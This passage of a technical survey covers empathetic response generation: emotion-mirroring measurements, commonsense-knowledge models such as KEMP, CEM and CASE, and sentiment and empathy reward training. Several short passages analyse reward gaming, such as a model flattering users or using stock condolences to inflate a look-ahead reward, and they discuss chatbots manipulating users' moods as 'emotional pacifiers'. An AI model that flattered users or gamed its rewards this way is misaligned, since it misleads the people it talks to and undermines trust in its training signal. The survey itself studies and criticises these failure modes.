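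Recent chat models write empathetic replies without any of this machinery, and Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, measured how far one of them mirrors. They chose Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and ten of the 32 labels. For each label e they averaged the model's internal vectors over 400 situation descriptions and subtracted the average for all ten labels. The difference, dₑ, is a direction that marks what sets that emotion apart. They then compared the Speaker's first message and the model's reply with this direction:

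drift = cos(h_message, dₑ) − cos(h_reply, dₑ)

Here h is the internal vector for the message or the reply. A drift near zero means the reply keeps the Speaker's emotion, and a large positive drift means it moves away from that emotion. Across 200 replies, the average similarity fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies. The drift was −0.07 for "grateful" and 0.02 for "hopeful", but 0.23 for "angry" and 0.27 for "furious". The Speaker's own emotion was the closest of the ten directions to the reply in 85% of the grateful cases, 10% of the furious ones and none of the devastated ones.

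The exact values are uncertain because there were only 20 messages per emotion, but the pattern resembles the one assumed in MIME, where replies stay close to happy feelings and depart from unhappy ones. These departures don't seem to result from the model failing to recognize the emotion. A simple classifier using the model's internal vectors chose the correct label out of ten for 63.6% of the situation descriptions, compared with 54.6% for one using only word frequencies.

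Bollepally and colleagues count a reply as affectively empathetic if it aligns with the other person's state or responds to it, but they measure only alignment. They also told the model to act as a medical assistant and to answer in one or two sentences, which may have encouraged a calm tone. No one rated the replies, so a large drift for "furious" could come from replies that calmed the Speaker or from replies that dismissed the anger.

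## Adding commonsense and emotional word knowledge

MoEL and MIME infer the Speaker's emotion from the conversation alone, which is difficult when the words only imply it. In the KEMP paper's opening example, a Speaker has coughed up blood and fears cancer. Most adults would think of hospitals and bad news, but the word "cancer" may have appeared only a few times in the training of a small model trained almost entirely on EmpatheticDialogues. Several research groups therefore gave their models knowledge from outside the dataset.

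Li, Li and colleagues (2020) argued that adding such knowledge would help in *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Knowledge Enhancing and Emotion Dependency Modeling*, an early version of the KEMP paper. They found that human replies almost never repeated a content word from the conversation (0.5% of dialogues), but that in 80.1% of dialogues, links from the earlier words to related concepts would have given a chatbot a hint about the reply. The 80.1% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the database they used has millions of links and many conversations would probably also connect to a reply from a different conversation.

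### Where the knowledge comes from

That database is ConceptNet, a graph of 3.1 million concepts with 5.9 million statements about how they relate. Each statement has a head concept, one of 38 relations, a tail concept and a confidence score, usually from 1 to 10. For example, one statement links "loneliness" to "socialize" through the relation CausesDesire, with a confidence score of 3.464.

NRC-VAD is a list of about 20,000 English words with three scores from 0 to 1: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (weak to powerful). "Nice" scores 0.93, 0.442 and 0.65. NRC-VAD is a different list from the NRC lexicon in EmpDG.

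ATOMIC, which covers events instead of words, is a collection of if-then inferences about everyday life, such as what a person probably wanted before doing something. COMET is a language model fine-tuned on ATOMIC so that it can also make inferences about events that the collection lacks. It takes a sentence and a relation as input and writes short guesses. In *CEM*, Sabour, Zheng and Huang (2021) used five of ATOMIC's relations for the person in an event. They left out a sixth, which covers the person's character, because judging someone is not part of empathising with them.

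The table below shows some of COMET's guesses for two Speakers. One Speaker was very happy to finally see an ultrasound result, which the doctor had put in an envelope so that the couple could record their reaction to the baby's sex. *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives this example. The other Speaker complains that friends never pay for anything and always look to the Speaker when the bill comes. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) reproduces COMET's output for that conversation.

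| Relation | What COMET guesses | Ultrasound | Unpaid bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | What the person intended | to know the gender | to avoid paying |
| xNeed | What had to happen first | to have an ultrasound | to go to the restaurant |
| xWant | What the person wants next | to show it to their friends | to get a refund |
| xEffect | What happens to the person | we get excited | they do not want to pay |
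| xReact | How the person feels | happy, excited, relieved | annoyed, angry, happy, satisfied |

COMET's guesses about the ultrasound are sensible but repetitive. Several of its guesses about the bill describe the friends rather than the Speaker, such as wanting to avoid paying and feeling "satisfied" after a free meal. COMET apparently took the friends as the main characters because they are the subject of the sentence. For the same Speaker's situation description, which begins "I am so sick of being used by my friends", all five of its guesses at the reaction were unpleasant emotions.

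### KEMP: related words, ranked by emotional strength

KEMP combines ConceptNet with NRC-VAD. The formulas below are from the 2020 version, then called Know-EDG, and the results are from the finished system.

KEMP first looks up each content word of the conversation in ConceptNet. It discards unsuitable relations, such as NotHasProperty, and any statement whose confidence is 0.1 or less after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. It then gives each remaining concept c, found through the word x, a score:

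score = η(c) + cos(x, c) + s

Here s is the rescaled confidence, and the cosine measures how similar the two words' vectors are. The emotional intensity η depends on the concept's valence V and arousal A:

η(c) = min-max( √[ (V − ½)² + (A/2)² ] )

The min-max function again rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Before rescaling, "nice" has an intensity of √(0.43² + 0.221²) = 0.48, and "happiness", with a valence of 0.96 and an arousal of 0.732, has 0.59. Squaring removes the sign, so pleasantness and unpleasantness raise the score equally. For a Speaker who had gone skydiving, KEMP selected concepts including "pain", "scared", "excited" and "furious". The rest of the model has to determine which of these emotional words fit, because the score measures only their intensity.

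KEMP keeps at most five concepts per word and ten per conversation, and builds a graph from them. The nodes are the words of the conversation, the concepts and one summary node. Links run from each word to the next, from each concept to its word, and between the summary node and the others. In graph-aware attention, each node takes in information only from its neighbours:

v̂ᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W vⱼ

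The sum runs over the neighbours j of node i. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 and depend on how well the vectors for i and j match. The vector for "cancer" can therefore take in information from the linked concept "hospital" before ordinary Transformer layers pass information between all the nodes.

The model then summarises the emotion of the whole graph as a weighted average of the final node vectors ṽᵢ:

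E = Σᵢ [ exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ) ] ṽᵢ

Another layer turns E into probabilities for the 32 emotion labels. The weighting is mild because η lies between 0 and 1. The most intense word in a conversation can count at most e ≈ 2.7 times as much as the least intense one, so a few neutral words can together outweigh it.

The decoder starts from this emotional signal in place of a first word, and at every step it combines E with its ordinary attention to the context. It can also copy a word from the graph:

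p(y) = p_g × p_vocabulary(y) + (1 − p_g) × p_copy(y)

The model recomputes the share p_g for each word. Copying gives it a direct way to use "scared" in a reply to a Speaker who never wrote the word.

Li, Li and colleagues say KEMP's decoder models how one person's emotion depends on the other's. To show that this dependency exists, they trained a classifier on the Speakers' messages and applied it to the Listeners' replies. Speaker and Listener often received the same label, and some pairs of different labels also recurred. But KEMP learns its emotion signal from the Speaker's label, and like MIME, it has only the human replies from which to learn how the Listener's emotion depends on the Speaker's.

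KEMP predicted the correct label 39.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for EmpDG, the best earlier system in the study. Three annotators rated 100 dialogues and gave KEMP 3.49 for empathy, EmpDG 3.45 and a plain Transformer 3.11. KEMP's lead over EmpDG in these ratings is negligible, but it won their direct comparison by 35.5% to 21.3%, which is a clear margin if that comparison also used 300 judgements. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced the emotional decoder with an ordinary one, accuracy fell to 35.4%, but perplexity improved from 36.89 to 36.14.

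RoBERTa-GPT2 selects concepts in much the same way but needs no graph. The program KeyBERT extracts up to ten keywords from the conversation. Liu and colleagues look these up in ConceptNet, apply similar filters and the same three-part score, and keep up to three concepts per keyword and at most ten in all. They then put each keyword, relation and concept as plain text before the reply that GPT-2 generates.

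### CEM: guessing what the Speaker wants and feels

Sabour and colleagues objected that earlier systems concentrated on the Speaker's emotion and neglected cognitive empathy. Their system, CEM, passes the last message of the conversation to COMET and collects five guesses for each of the five relations.

CEM treats the guesses about feelings (xReact) as affective and the other four relations as cognitive. One encoder reads the affective guesses and another reads the cognitive ones, and CEM reduces each relation to a single vector. It attaches each vector to every word of the encoded context and encodes the result again, which gives five versions of the context. It predicts the emotion label from the affective version.

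To choose among them, CEM joins the five versions into one long vector H for each word and computes

H̃ = MLP( σ(H) ⊙ H )

where σ is the sigmoid function, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and MLP is a small network that mixes the result for the decoder. This is a weaker form of selection than the name "knowledge selection" suggests. An entry of 2 always keeps 88% of its value and an entry of −2 always keeps 12%, because the gate has no learned weights of its own, unlike the one in MIME. And since CEM has already merged the five guesses for each relation, it can no longer keep "to get a refund" and drop "to pay the bill".

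The last component deals with stock phrases. CEM adds a diversity loss that counts common words for less. If fᵢ is the relative frequency of word i, its weight is

wᵢ = 1 − fᵢ / max f

Suppose the commonest word makes up 5% of the text and "sorry" 1%. "Sorry" then has a weight of 0.8, the commonest word has 0, and a rare word such as "enchiladas" has nearly 1. After rescaling the weights to average 1, CEM minimises

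L = L_reply + L_emotion + 1.5 × L_diversity

where L_diversity is the usual loss for the human reply with each word's term multiplied by its weight.

Sabour and colleagues justify this loss with a table in which more than half of the training replies contain "sorry to hear". That can hardly be true of the human Listeners' replies, since about half of the stories are happy. The proportion may instead describe replies generated by trained models.

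| | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 37.62 | 2.02 | – |
| Multitask Transformer | 37.75 | 1.67 | 33.6% |
| CEM | 36.11 | 2.99 | 39.1% |
| CEM without the diversity loss | 35.60 | 1.96 | 38.8% |

CEM's replies are more varied than those of the other models only because of its diversity loss. Without that loss, CEM's distinct-2 is slightly lower than the plain Transformer's, even with all of COMET's inferences. The baselines were trained without the loss, so comparing their variety with CEM's is not a fair test of commonsense knowledge. SEEK, CASE and Qi's system also use the loss, so the same problem affects them.

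Three workers compared replies to 100 contexts. On empathy, they clearly preferred CEM to MoEL (52.0% to 38.0%) and to EmpDG (54.3% to 33.3%). Sabour and colleagues also report a significant win over MIME, but the margin was 50.3% to 41.6%, or about 151 judgements to 125, which could be due to chance.

Commonsense knowledge can make a reply more specific. In one conversation, the Speaker had decided to get a puppy and "put the word out". The human Listener did not understand the idiom and asked, "Put what word?" MIME and EmpDG both replied that the Speaker must be proud. CEM, whose inferences from COMET included "to get a dog", replied, "That is great! Did you get a good dog?"

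### SEEK, CARE and CASE

Later systems kept this kind of knowledge but used it differently. SEEK, from Wang, Li and colleagues, addresses two complaints about CEM, that it assumes one emotion for the whole conversation and that it can use a guess that conflicts with the Speaker's mood. When a Speaker listening to old Tupac songs wrote about missing their youth, CEM replied, "That sounds like fun!"

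SEEK runs COMET on every utterance and passes the utterances and COMET's guesses through a network that reads the sequence in both directions. The network learns to label each utterance, predict the label of the coming reply and predict the emotion of the whole dialogue. The utterance labels come from Welivita and Pu, who added nine intents, such as questioning, to the 32 emotions. The utterance vectors then attend to the individual words of COMET's guesses, so SEEK can give more weight to those that fit the emotion, which CEM's gate cannot do.

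SEEK found the correct dialogue label 41.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for CEM in the same study. Their empathy ratings were nearly the same, at 3.02 for SEEK and 2.99 for CEM. SEEK's reply to the Tupac fan began "I do not like that" and continued with a slightly ungrammatical statement about getting back the old times. Wang, Li and colleagues consider this reply a success because its tone is nostalgic, but the Speaker might have preferred CEM's.

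In *CARE*, Wang, Cheng and Li (2022) aimed to connect the causes in a story with each other. In one of their examples, a Speaker was impressed by a brother's killing in a video game. A method that checks each word separately against the emotion finds no link between killing and being impressed, because that link makes sense only when killing is also linked to the game.

CARE builds a graph of 800 words, including the Speaker's own words, the emotion label and their neighbours in a database called Cause Effect Graph. It gives each word i a vector zᵢ and estimates the probability of a link as

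p(link between i and j) = σ(zᵢ · zⱼ)

All of a word's links depend on the same vector, so the model can't evaluate them independently. During training, it receives a graph that also contains links from the Speaker's next message, and it learns to predict them. The decoder attends to the 512 most probable links as well as to the conversation. However, swapping i and j doesn't change the formula's value, and CARE represents each link by adding the two words' vectors, which also loses their order. The decoder therefore learns that two things are related but not which one caused the other.

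CARE's perplexity averaged 32.84 over five training runs, compared with 36.59 for KEMP, the next best. That is the largest improvement among these small models, but CARE may have had an unfair advantage. It takes the Speaker's emotion label as an input, and its method has no step for predicting the label, so it appears to use the correct label, which the benchmark hides. CARE's empathy rating of 2.83 was barely above CEM's 2.77 and MoEL's 2.73. KEMP received 2.26, well below MoEL, which uses no outside knowledge. Wang, Cheng and Li suggest that KEMP's knowledge suits small talk in general and isn't aimed at empathy.

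Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2022) combined COMET with ConceptNet in *CASE*. They objected that CEM handles the Speaker's situation and feelings separately, although the same wish to go to the beach calls for different replies depending on whether the Speaker is excited or disappointed. CASE splits the last message into parts and builds two graphs, one from COMET's cognitive inferences about each part and one from emotional concepts selected as in KEMP.

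Training then aligns the two kinds of information. For a cognitive vector a and an emotional vector b, CASE computes a match score

f(a, b) = σ(aᵀ W b)

and learns to give pairs from the same conversation higher scores than mismatched ones, much as a retrieval model learns to match contexts with replies. It does this once for the conversation as a whole and again for each of COMET's guesses, which it pairs with the predicted reaction to the same part of the message.

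CASE reached 40.2% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for CEM in the same study. Workers preferred CASE to CEM on empathy by 53.2% to 34.6% over 200 contexts, the clearest human evaluation result among these systems. Removing the alignment lowered CASE's empathy rating from 3.48 to 3.14.

Qi's system adds a filter to CEM that weights the five relations by their relevance to the conversation. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 46.1%, but the system also reads the situation description, which the benchmark hides from the Listener. Without the component that merges inferences from the description with those from the dialogue, accuracy was only 36.6%. In a blind comparison on 100 contexts, people preferred Qi's system for empathy in 48 cases and CEM in 37, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model acting as judge slightly preferred CEM. The filter gave little weight to the emotional guesses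 (xReact), on average 0.11 for the dialogue and 0.05 for the description, where the average relation gets 1. But emotional information also reaches the decoder by other routes, and the decoder can still attend to xReact. When it generated "terrible" in one reply, about 99% of its attention to the inferences from the dialogue went to xReact.

### How much did the knowledge contribute?

All of these systems add layers, encoders or training losses along with the knowledge, so a better score doesn't show that the knowledge was responsible. Ablations, in which researchers remove one part and retrain the model, are the best available evidence. Each cell below gives the result with the knowledge, then without it.

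| What was removed | Correct label | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEMP: concepts | 39.3% → 38.8% | 36.89 → 36.42 | 2.29 → 2.09 |
| CEM: affective guesses | 39.1% → 33.8% | 36.11 → 36.49 | 2.99 → 2.52 |
| CEM: cognitive guesses | 39.1% → 36.4% | 36.11 → 36.63 | 2.99 → 2.47 |
| SEEK: all guesses | 41.9% → 41.1% | 37.09 → 37.35 | 3.23 → 1.19 |
| CASE: both graphs | 40.2% → 28.0% | 35.37 → 36.10 | 4.01 → 3.50 |
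| RoBERTa-GPT2: concepts | 51.5% → 52.6% | 13.57 → 14.97 | 11.68 → 10.47 |

KEMP's concepts made almost no difference to its accuracy. The half point that KEMP lost is less than the standard error, which is about 0.7 points for an accuracy near 39% on about 5,000 test replies. Size mattered far more, with accuracy rising to 45.9% when Li, Li and colleagues enlarged KEMP to the dimensions of DialoGPT, apparently without DialoGPT's pretraining.

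CASE's drop of 12 points without its graphs exaggerates their value. The multitask Transformer, a much simpler model with no outside knowledge, scored 34.7% in the same study, which is higher than CASE without its graphs. MIME without its emotion groups also did worse than a much simpler model. Part of the 12 points therefore only makes up for this deficit, and the full CASE model beats the multitask Transformer by 5.5 points.

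The evidence for improved emotion recognition is strongest for CEM's affective guesses, since removing them lowered accuracy to the level of the multitask Transformer. But a guess such as "happy, excited, hopeful" is already close to an emotion label, and it comes from a language model trained on far more text than CEM. The gain may be another benefit of pretraining, which can provide it more directly. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of BART, the kind of model on which CEM's COMET is based, and it scored 41.9% without any added knowledge. BlenderBot, which was pretrained for conversation, scored 47.0%.

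The same model's accuracy also varies considerably between studies. KEMP scored 39.3% in its own paper, 37.6% in SEEK's and 34.1% in CASE's. Most of the ablations have no reported repeat runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Removing the knowledge from KEMP, CEM or CASE also removes the parts of the network that process it. Two experiments largely avoid this problem. RoBERTa-GPT2 receives its concepts as text, so the network is essentially the same with and without them, and the concepts reduced perplexity by 9%. Its emotion classification accuracy didn't improve, but the classifier uses only the output of RoBERTa, which doesn't receive the concepts.

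In the other experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues kept SEEK's network but replaced COMET's inferences about the Speaker with inferences about the other people in the event. Accuracy fell to 38.3%, below the 41.1% for SEEK with no inferences, so the wrong content can hurt accuracy. But distinct-2 was 2.88, much closer to the full system's 3.23 than to the 1.19 without inferences. Most of the extra variety seems to come from having additional text to draw on, whether or not it is about the right person.

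A stricter test would give each conversation the guesses from a different conversation, much as Rashkin and colleagues tried newsgroup topics in place of emotions. None of the ablations in these papers does this.

Human ratings support the added components more strongly than the automatic scores do. CASE's empathy rating fell from 3.48 to 3.02 without its graphs, and CARE's fell from 2.83 to 2.38 without the network that predicts new links. Both drops are too large to be due to chance. That version of CARE still had the links it found in the Speaker's own words, so the result supports predicting unstated causes rather than the database itself. Every version of CARE also kept the emotion label in its graph.

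The benefit is usually smaller in models already pretrained on large amounts of text. Adding CASE's components to BlenderBot raised accuracy from 47.0% to 49.2% but made perplexity slightly worse (15.22 to 15.40). KEMP's components improved DialoGPT's perplexity from 15.57 to 15.21. RoBERTa-GPT2 is the exception, with a 1.4-point drop in perplexity.

COMET is a language model fine-tuned on if-then statements, so a much larger model may be able to make the same inferences without it. Recent systems have moved toward having the larger model do the reasoning. Qi describes CFEG (2024), which fine-tunes a large language model to reason step by step about the cause of an emotion but still uses COMET's inferences, and STRIDE-ED (2026), which plans a strategy for the reply before writing it.

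## Training on sentiment and empathy rewards

KEMP, CEM and their successors gave models more information, but those models still learned mainly by predicting the human Listener's words. Other researchers changed the training objective to also reward replies that have the right sentiment, cheer the Speaker up, or express empathy.

### Why likelihood training produces stock replies

Suppose 100 Speakers describe a bereavement. Ten Listeners answer "I'm sorry to hear that", and the other 90 each write something different about the person who died. A model that can't match the specific replies to their stories minimises its loss by giving the stock reply a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.01. Those probabilities accurately reflect how often each reply occurs, but if the model then writes its most probable reply, all 100 Speakers get "I'm sorry to hear that".

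The loss also does not depend on how bad a mistake is. If the Listener wrote "sorry" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.6, the word adds 0.51 to the loss, whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "so" or to "glad". Because the model only continues human replies during training, training never evaluates the replies it would write itself.

One remedy is to add a sentiment term, computed from the network's internal vectors, to the loss. Another is to let the model write a complete reply and score it with a reward. Rewards are harder to use because a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the score, unchanged, so the parameters can't be adjusted by ordinary backpropagation from the score.

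### Adding a sentiment term to the loss

Zaranis, Paraskevopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *EmpBot*, started from T5, a pretrained network with an encoder and a decoder. They sorted the 32 emotion labels into 15 positive and 17 negative ones and trained a small classifier to predict the Speaker's side from the context. The classifier's first layer turns the context into a list of 300 numbers, c, and the reply into another, r. The full loss is

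L = L_reply + 0.4 × L_sentiment + 0.4 × (1 − cos(c, r))

L_sentiment is the classifier's loss. The last term, called "empathy forcing", is small when the context and the reply have similar sentiment. For example, if a sad reply to a sad story has a cosine of 0.5 with the story, the term adds 0.2 to the loss. If a cheerful reply has a cosine of −0.5, it adds 0.6.

The term is based on the assumption that an empathetic chatbot should mirror the Speaker's sentiment, so it also penalizes a hopeful reply to an anxious Speaker. It does prevent some bad mistakes. When a Speaker was about to visit an amusement park, T5 without the sentiment terms replied, "I'm sorry to hear that," while EmpBot replied, "That sounds like fun!" But a stock phrase with the right polarity is enough to score well on the term. When a Speaker had felt isolated in Hong Kong with a baby and a travelling husband, EmpBot replied,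 "I'm sorry to hear that. Is he still in Hong Kong?"

The sentiment terms barely changed perplexity and BLEU. Fifteen volunteers each compared EmpBot with the plain T5 on seven conversations. They judged EmpBot more empathetic in 69 of 105 comparisons, well above chance, when they knew only whether the Speaker's emotion was positive or negative. When they knew the exact emotion, they chose EmpBot in 62 of 105, which is borderline significant. The difference between the two results could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect from a loss that distinguishes only positive from negative emotions.

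Majumder, Ghosal and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplars-guided Empathetic Response Generation Controlled by the Elements of Human Communication*, took the target from the human reply instead of the Speaker. Their system, LEMPEx, uses VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of a text from −1 to 1. VADER scores the Listener's reply, the model predicts that score from its decoder's internal state, and the loss is the squared error:

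L_sentiment = (ŝ − s)²

If a Listener's reassuring answer scores s = 0.6 and the model predicts ŝ = 0.2, the loss is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. Because the target is the sentiment of the Listener's answer, the model can learn to comfort the Speaker as well as mirror their feelings. LEMPEx has three similar losses, one for each EPITOME mechanism. However, the prediction comes from an internal vector, so a network could learn to predict the right sentiment without expressing it in words. *Generating empathetic responses by injecting anticipated emotion* (2021) uses a finer target, comparing a distribution over emotions predicted from the earlier utterances with the true one.

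### Sentiment look-ahead

Sentiment look-ahead, introduced in 2019, rewards a reply for its expected effect on the Speaker. In *Learning to converse with empathy in open-domain dialogue systems*, Shin (2020) analysed the weaknesses of the first version and proposed three improved versions.

The method needs two additional models. A classifier labels the sentiment of the Speakers' messages. A predictor then learns to guess the sentiment of the Speaker's next message from the context x and the Listener's reply. During training, the dialogue model samples a reply ŷ of its own, and the predictor scores it. In its simplest form the reward is

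R = p(the Speaker's next message is positive | x, ŷ)

The Speaker's mood before the reply is the same for every candidate, so ranking replies by this probability also ranks them by how much they should improve that mood.

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, gets around the problem of all-or-nothing word choices by changing the probability of the sampled reply as a whole:

L_reward = −(R − b) × log p(ŷ | x)

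The baseline b is an estimate of the usual reward. A reply that beats it becomes more probable, and a reply that falls short becomes less so. Without a baseline, even a poor reply with a reward of 0.2 would become more probable. Because a model trained on the reward alone could drift into ungrammatical text that happens to score well, the method mixes in the usual likelihood loss for the human reply:

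L = λ L_reward + (1 − λ) L_reply

This example of one update uses invented numbers. A model has only two possible replies to the promotion story. It gives "You must be so proud" a probability of 0.2 and "Congrats! That's great!", which the Listener wrote, a probability of 0.8. The model computes these probabilities from two scores, and the first reply's score minus the second's is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The model samples "You must be so proud", the predictor gives it a reward of 0.9, and the baseline is 0.6.

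- **Reward only:** the advantage is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. With a step size of 1, the sampled reply's score rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24 and the other score falls by 0.24. The difference becomes −0.91, and the probability of "You must be so proud" rises from 0.20 to 0.29.
- **Likelihood only:** the score of the human reply rises by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the other falls by 0.2.
- **Both, with λ = 0.5:** the sampled reply's score rises by 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, and its probability ends at 0.206.

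The two losses nearly cancel in the mixed update. The likelihood term keeps the model fluent by holding it close to the human replies, but this also limits how far the reward can move it away from stock phrases. In a real model, REINFORCE multiplies the log-probability of every word in the reply by the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish the words that raised the reward from the rest.

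A predictor of the Speaker's next sentiment can be accurate and still be of little use for training. Someone who is miserable in one message is likely to be miserable in the next, whatever the Listener writes, so a predictor could do fairly well from the context alone. Training needs the part of the prediction that depends on the reply, and measuring accuracy with the reply removed would show how large that part is. The predictor's training data also came from Listeners who were told to be empathetic, so it contained few callous replies, and the predictor may score such replies inaccurately.

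Shin reports that the model trained with the best of the improved rewards significantly outperformed the other models on empathy, relevance and fluency. Beating plain likelihood training would not by itself show that looking ahead helps, because simply rewarding positive sentiment in the model's own reply might work just as well.

A model could raise its look-ahead reward without understanding anything, by flattering the Speaker or asking a sad Speaker about something cheerful. The stock condolence "I'm sorry to hear that" may also earn a high reward, because people tend to answer it with "Thank you", which a sentiment classifier scores as positive.

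### Should a chatbot try to improve the Speaker's mood?

In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) object that soothing people without a real basis can harm them. Emotions reflect what we value and move us to act. If a boss refuses someone a deserved promotion because of their gender, anger makes a colleague write a letter of complaint. A chatbot that calms the colleague makes the letter less likely and leaves the injustice in place. Curry and Cercas Curry call this an "emotional pacifier". Pleasant feelings can be misplaced too, such as pride in a nephew's maths results when he cheated.

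A friend also considers who the person is when deciding whether to soothe or encourage a feeling. Someone who rarely stands up for themselves may need their anger encouraged. To do the same, a chatbot would have to know the person's character and judge which traits are desirable. It is unclear who is responsible if it gets this wrong.

Their paper is about empathetic chatbots in general, especially ones that ask questions to regulate emotions. The argument is strongest against look-ahead, where a better mood is the objective and not just a side effect.

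The best reply is that people often feel better because someone has understood them. A more positive next message is then evidence of empathy, and it comes from the Speaker rather than an onlooker. A Listener can also calm someone without talking them out of their anger. If the Listener says that the boss's decision was unfair, the colleague may feel calmer and still be determined to complain. Any reply will affect the Speaker's feelings somehow, whether or not the model is trained on that effect. Curry and Cercas Curry themselves accept that validating feelings may be helpful in psychotherapy or education.

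This is a better defense of empathetic chatbots than of the reward. Look-ahead gives the same score to a Speaker who feels understood and one who enjoys flattery, and it considers only one message, long before anyone could know whether the colleague sent the letter. The objection therefore seems right when mood is the only target, but weaker when mood is one sign among several or the target is something else.

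### EmpRL: matching the Listener's level of empathy

In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train their system, EmpRL, with a reward for matching the human Listener's level of empathy without exceeding it.

They trained three classifiers, one for each EPITOME mechanism, on 3,084 pairs of posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit. Each classifier assigns a level to the Listener's reply and estimates the probability that the model's reply has the same level. The reward is

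R = exp( −Σᵢ CEᵢ )

where CEᵢ, the cross-entropy for mechanism i, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The exponential undoes the logarithms, so the reward is just the three probabilities multiplied together. Suppose the Listener's reply has a weak emotional reaction, no interpretation and a strong exploration, and the classifiers give the model's reply probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 for those levels. The reward is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.43.

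Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned T5 on EmpatheticDialogues and kept a frozen copy. For each word of a sampled reply they subtract a penalty,

0.2 × log( p(word) / p₀(word) )

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. Doubling the probability of a word costs 0.14, so the model can't abandon normal English cheaply. They then used PPO, a more cautious relative of REINFORCE. It estimates a baseline at every word and limits each update, giving no further credit for making a good word more than 1.2 times as probable as before.

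| | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Match with the Listener's empathy levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned only | 11.95 | 25.24 | 65.7 |
| EmpRL | 12.90 | 29.03 | 69.4 |
| EmpRL without the empathy reward | 12.10 | 25.13 | 65.9 |
| EmpRL without the penalty | 14.49 | 29.88 | 68.9 |

The right-hand column is an average F1 score. It rises only with the empathy reward, but the same classifiers produce both the reward and the score, so the rise mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. The gain in variety is better evidence that the model is not just giving stock replies.

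Human raters gave EmpRL 3.73 for empathy, compared with 3.20 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and 2.27 for CASE. They did not rate the fine-tuned T5, so it is unclear how much of EmpRL's score comes from the reward and how much from pretraining. In direct comparisons over 100 contexts, EmpRL won 42 against Llama 3 and lost 35. Ma and colleagues mark this difference as significant, but it could easily be due to chance. With two examples in its prompt and no training on the dataset, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 4.19 and beat EmpRL by 44 to 10.

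Matching the Listener's levels has a clear advantage over maximising all three, because it discourages a model from adding sympathy, an interpretation and a question to every reply. EmpRL gives such replies less reward whenever the Listener was more restrained. A model can still game this reward with a formula that usually produces the most common levels. And where the Listener wrote only "nice" to the Speaker with the enchiladas, the reward favours a reply with just as little empathy.

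### EmPO: preferring the right emotion to its opposite

A model can also learn from pairs of better and worse replies, without sampling any itself. *EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) builds such pairs from the emotion labels. The preferred reply is the human Listener's. The rejected one comes from a random conversation labeled with the opposite emotion on Plutchik's wheel, which arranges basic emotions in opposing pairs.

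They fine-tuned Zephyr, a chat model with seven billion parameters, on EmpatheticDialogues, and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where σ is the sigmoid function and p₀ again belongs to a frozen copy. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the human reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket is 1.39. With Sotolar and colleagues' β of 0.05, the loss falls only to 0.66, so the model has to separate the two replies much further before the loss is small.

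The table shows how far each version's replies were from the human replies on the three EPITOME mechanisms (lower is closer), along with their average length.

| | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 1.12 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 152 |
| Original Zephyr, told to be brief | 1.09 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 55 |
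| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 63 |

DPO improved the average, but all of the improvement was in emotional reactions. Interpretation and exploration, the cognitive side of empathy, moved further from the human replies. This fits how the pairs were made, since a rejected reply has the wrong emotion but may still contain a good interpretation of the story it was written for. DPO also made the replies much more varied. They had 256 different first words among them, compared with 48 after fine-tuning and 370 for the human Listeners.

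Topic is also an easier cue than emotion for telling the replies in a pair apart, because the rejected reply was written about a different story. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning to stay on topic and ignoring emotion. Rejecting random replies with the *same* emotion label would show how much the opposite emotions contribute.

Raters with an education in psychology or social work then judged 135 examples. They clearly preferred the original Zephyr, which had no training on EmpatheticDialogues, and rated the human Listeners' replies lowest. Sotolar and colleagues attribute this partly to length, because people tend to prefer longer answers. The DPO model did as well as or better than the brief version of Zephyr on most questions. Even so, the Listeners' low ratings are a problem for any method that treats their replies as the standard. *Empathy-R1* (2025) instead trains its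 reward model on replies from professional counsellors.

### Rewards from AI judges and simulated users

*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) kept the situations and emotion labels of EmpatheticDialogues but replaced the conversations. GPT-4o played a user with one of 671 profiles from an online personality forum, and also wrote and checked the supportive replies. The resulting dataset, KardiaBench, has 22,080 conversations averaging about eight exchanges.

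The Kardia-R1 model writes its understanding of the user, its reasoning, an emotion label and then the reply. Its reward is the average of three parts: whether the four sections are in the right format, whether the label is correct, and a language model's score for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the persona, and safety. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to the same context and uses the group as its own baseline:

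advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

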